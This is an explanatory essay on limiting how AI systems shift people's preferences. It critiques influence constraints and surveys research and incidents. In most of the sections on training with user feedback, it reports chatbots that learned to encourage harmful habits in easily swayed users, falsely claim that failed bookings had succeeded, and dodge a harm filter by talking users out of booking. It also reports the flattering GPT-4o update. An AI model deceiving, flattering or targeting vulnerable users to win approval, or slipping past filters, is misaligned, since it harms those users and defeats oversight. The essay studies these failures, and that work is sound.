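Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast a system changes people, but the formula limits how far people are from the baseline at any step. Suppose δ is 2 and B is 10. A policy that shifts Bob by 2 immediately and keeps him there for five steps satisfies both limits. A policy that shifts him by 0.5 at each step exceeds δ at the fifth step, when the gap reaches 2.5, although it never moves him quickly. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap the change in the gap from one step to the next.

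The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a feed has an even chance of making Bob a committed conspiracy theorist or an equally committed sceptic, his expected preferences may match the baseline, which would make Δₜ zero. Averaging the distances instead of the preferences would avoid this.

Another constraint in the paper limits how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole experience, judged by his final preferences. A converted Bob would probably approve of his conversion, so this constraint wouldn't prevent it. Bounded influence could prevent it if the model predicted the conversion.

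Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point. They leave the baseline, the distance and both limits open, and report no experiments. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For example, one might compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with inaction. They also say inaction is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since helping them may require changing what they want.

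A cap depends on the forecast as much as a penalty does. If the model predicts a shift of 1, the policy satisfies a cap of 5 even when the true shift is 8. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences are hidden, one could compare what people would choose in a fixed situation, which a randomized trial could measure directly.

### Who chooses the models

When there are several models, whoever chooses them has much of the power to decide. In the earlier example, a team that wants to launch P only has to argue that models 3 and 4 are implausible, since P then scores 8 in the worst case. An opponent can block Q by adding model 4. Neither has to change the objective or the penalty weight, so an outsider who reviewed only those would miss the choice of models that determined the result.

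A company has a commercial reason to leave out models that predict strong influence. An outside body could choose the models instead, or the company could commit to a rule before it knew which policies each model would block. A reasonable rule would be to include every model consistent with the available data. This would keep both explanations of the urn example, because they fit logs of free choices equally well.

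Taken literally, though, that rule includes far too many models. Any preferences fit any behaviour under some choice model, so the set would contain models in which even the most innocent policy harms people. Under the worst-case rule, the best option would then nearly always be to do nothing. Somebody has to decide which models are unreasonable and exclude them, which again requires normative assumptions.

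The opposite failure occurs when every model in the set is wrong in the same way. A worst-case rule protects people only against possibilities that some model represents. Suppose policy Z has a benefit of 7 and shifts people by 8 through a chatbot's tone of voice, which none of the four models takes into account. All four models predict no shift, so Z scores 7 under each of them, but its true score is −9. An equal-weight average, the worst case and the regret rule would all choose Z over P, Q and doing nothing, and Z would satisfy any cap on predicted influence.

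Adding more models from the same logs wouldn't help if the logs don't record tone. A trial on people might help, if it measured the right outcome for long enough. A measured shift of 8, where every model predicted 0, would show that the set of models was missing something important. A developer could decide in advance to withdraw any policy whose measured effect fell outside the range of predictions, instead of switching to the closest model.

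## Chatbots trained on user feedback and the users who are most easily swayed

In the examples so far, each policy had a single predicted shift in preferences. A chatbot can respond differently to each user, so one policy may barely affect most users but greatly change a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned to behave well with most users and harmfully with the few who rewarded harmful behavior.

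### Training on simulated approval

Developers have usually trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free. Williams and colleagues tested what training on user ratings might do to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the top sixteenth of conversations and avoid the bottom sixteenth, then repeated the process with new conversations.

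| Setting | Why approval was misleading | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users wanted support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to put users off booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk enjoyed it at first and rated later answers higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
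| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

When every user rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on it and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

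The chatbot could also use cues unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The rarer gameable users are, the stronger the cue the chatbot needs to identify them. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The answer then increases the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds that a given user is gameable start at 1 to 49, so the cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. Two independent cues would be enough if each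 were just over 7 times as common.

The notes in the 2% test were a nearly perfect cue to which users were gameable. The variations with other cues used equal numbers of gameable and other users, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could find a small minority of gameable users who were also hard to recognize. Longer conversations would give the chatbot more cues to combine.

The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" because it didn't involve deep or lasting changes in users' preferences. If a user already wants to gamble and gives encouragement a high rating, their preferences may not have changed at all. An objective that penalizes only preference change would not protect the user in that case.

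### What safety training and filters achieved

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from public safety datasets in every round of training. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

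In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this tactic, although the researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that hiding errors was deceptive. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed.

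Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored about the same as before on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users). Adding safety data improved some scores but didn't make the chatbot safer for gameable users. General tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a developer would have to inspect conversations like those used in training to find it.

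The chatbot's stated reasons could be misleading too. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and the experiments don't indicate how common it would be with real users.

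### How an average hides a badly affected minority

Suppose a chatbot shifts the preferences of 98% of its users by 0.1 and those of the other 2% by 5. The average shift is

0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.198

The chatbot would easily meet a limit of 0.5 on the average shift, even though 20,000 of every million users would change greatly. It would still meet the limit if 80,000 of every million shifted by 5.

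The forecast of the average is correct here, but a model that treats all users alike can get even the average wrong if the chatbot targets particular people. Suppose the figures above come from an older chatbot that flattered everyone. A model fitted to that chatbot's logs estimates that flattery shifts each user by 0.198. A new chatbot flatters only the 2% who are easily swayed and has no effect on anyone else. The model predicts an average shift of 0.02 × 0.198, or about 0.004, but the true average is 0.1, which is 25 times as large. The new chatbot's penalty would be a fiftieth of the old one's, even though it changes the same 20,000 people by just as much.

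### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that passed its aggregate tests. The company released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

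Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in a randomized comparison seemed to like it, judging by aggregate measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users.

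Breaking these results down by type of user might not have helped. If someone enjoys hearing that his anger is justified, his approval counts in the update's favour whether the results cover a small group or the whole sample. The company needed both a measure of harm and a way to see who was harmed.

OpenAI doesn't report whether some users were affected much more than others, or whether anyone's preferences changed. The problem became clear within about two days of the full release, when the company looked at early usage and feedback. OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice if the model had flattered only 2% of its users.

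### What companies have counted in real conversations

Two later reports estimate how often signs of vulnerability or harm appear in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly users show signs of severe distress or strong attachment to the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

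| Sign | Share | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
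| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | Claude conversations |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Claude conversations |

The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people, and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The three groups of users overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

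Such rare signs are also hard to measure. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, the measured share would be 0.1% even if nobody was affected. For the Claude conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, ratings that close could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

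An overall average can hide large differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

None of these figures measures a change in preferences. OpenAI's estimates describe users' condition but don't show whether ChatGPT caused it, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential rather than actual effects, because a conversation rarely reveals what someone values. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow how a person changed over weeks or months.

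The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring an effect on people. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and some acted on them. This changes θ, which includes beliefs, but doesn't necessarily change what those users value. Other users sent messages Claude had written and then regretted it. Someone who feels that a message "wasn't me" probably still has the values the message went against.

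Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many regretted it. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage harm that users notice but might encourage other kinds. But the ratings don't show whether the same users would have liked a better answer even more.

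The incentive may be weaker when a developer doesn't train on raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This didn't much change how common disempowering answers were.

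### Limits for the worst-affected users

A designer could protect a minority by limiting the shift among the people a policy affects most. This resembles the tail-risk penalties discussed earlier, except that it averages over the worst-affected people instead of the least favourable models. The table shows the effect of applying a limit of 0.5 to the chatbot that shifts 2% of its users by 5.

| What the limit applies to | Shift | Does the chatbot pass? |
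|---|---|---|
| Average of all users | 0.198 | Yes |
| User at the 95th percentile | 0.1 | Yes |
| Average of the worst-affected 25% | 0.49 | Yes |
| Average of the worst-affected 20% | 0.59 | No |
| Average of the worst-affected 5% | 2.06 | No |

A limit at the 95th percentile does not account for what happens to the worst-affected 5%, but an average over that group does.

These calculations assume the designer knows how shifts vary between users. A model with no variation between users would predict a shift of 0.198 even for the worst-affected users, so the chatbot would pass every test in the table.

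The designer could instead set separate limits for groups chosen in advance, such as teenagers or people who mention a crisis. A trial can measure the average shift in each group. But the chatbot may target users by some other trait, as the simulated chatbot did with favourite colours. If the easily swayed users are spread evenly across the designer's groups, the average shift in every group will look safe.

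### Modelling differences that the data don't record

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a preference model pools feedback from people who differ in ways the data don't record. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of US financial aid, but most users have high incomes and would prefer to read about something else.

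Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons with an alternative worth 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual training method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the information out.

They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much the difference matters to them. A large benefit or harm to a minority can therefore have little effect on the data.

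The proposed remedy is a preference model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. A cautious designer can then score answers by the bottom of that range. The test used comparisons in which half the raters had judged helpfulness and half had judged harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The best model using cautious scoring did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower.

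This is a promising result, but each set of instructions accounted for half the data. A group that supplies 2% of the ratings would be much harder to detect. The method also estimates how people differ in what they value now, but a limit on influence requires knowing how they differ in susceptibility, or how easily a system can change them.

### Why trials say little about one person

A randomized trial estimates average effects on groups, not the effect on each user, so it doesn't identify which users are susceptible. Researchers can get closer by comparing smaller groups that they define before the trial. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 experiment, estimates average effects on six outcomes and then compares people who already supported the cause with those who didn't. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. For a group that makes up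 2% of a trial, the margin of error is about seven times as wide as for the whole sample.

Conversations add a further difficulty because users help to shape them, even when researchers assign people to chatbots at random. If some people draw more flattery from a chatbot and later change their minds, the flattery may have caused the change, or they may have been looking for agreement because their views were already shifting. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, which an ordinary trial can identify, from the effects of what happens in the conversation, which may require further assumptions or experiments on individual messages. To learn who is susceptible to flattery, a company might have to flatter people at random, including some it has reason to think are vulnerable.

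### A separate model for each user

An alternative is to learn each user's preferences individually. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist and neglects people with unusual preferences.

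Gârbacea accepts that a system that knows someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could also use that knowledge to manipulate them, and could gradually shift their preferences in commercially or politically useful directions. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which lets a chatbot adapt its style and tone to each user but keeps facts and safety rules the same for everyone. It also requires extra safeguards for emotional conversations and vulnerable users.

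These boundaries are hard to apply. Tone was part of the problem with the GPT-4o update, so adapting tone to each user isn't always harmless. A chatbot also has to recognize vulnerable users before it can treat them more carefully. OpenAI describes using this kind of information protectively, in "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognize signs of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time.

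Knowing which users are easily swayed can make a chatbot more dangerous if its objective is slightly wrong. Suppose a chatbot is trained to maximize approval, and flattery raises the approval of easily swayed users by 3 and lowers everyone else's by 1. If 2% of users are easily swayed and the chatbot can't tell who they are, flattering a user changes approval by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.92 on average, so it flatters nobody. If it can identify them, it raises approval by flattering only them.

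If the chatbot instead has an accurate model, it predicts that flattery will shift easily swayed users by 5 and others by 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1, flattering an easily swayed user scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the chatbot still flatters nobody. With a weight of 0.5, the score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the chatbot flatters only the easily swayed users, whom the model was supposed to protect.

A company could keep the susceptibility estimates in a separate monitoring system, but a chatbot can learn whom to target without them. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did so from ratings and cues in the conversation. It would also help to base the reward on ratings from outside annotators instead of users. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. It could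 still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who don't know the user may also mark down an answer that suits an unusual person well, which is the problem that individual models were meant to solve.
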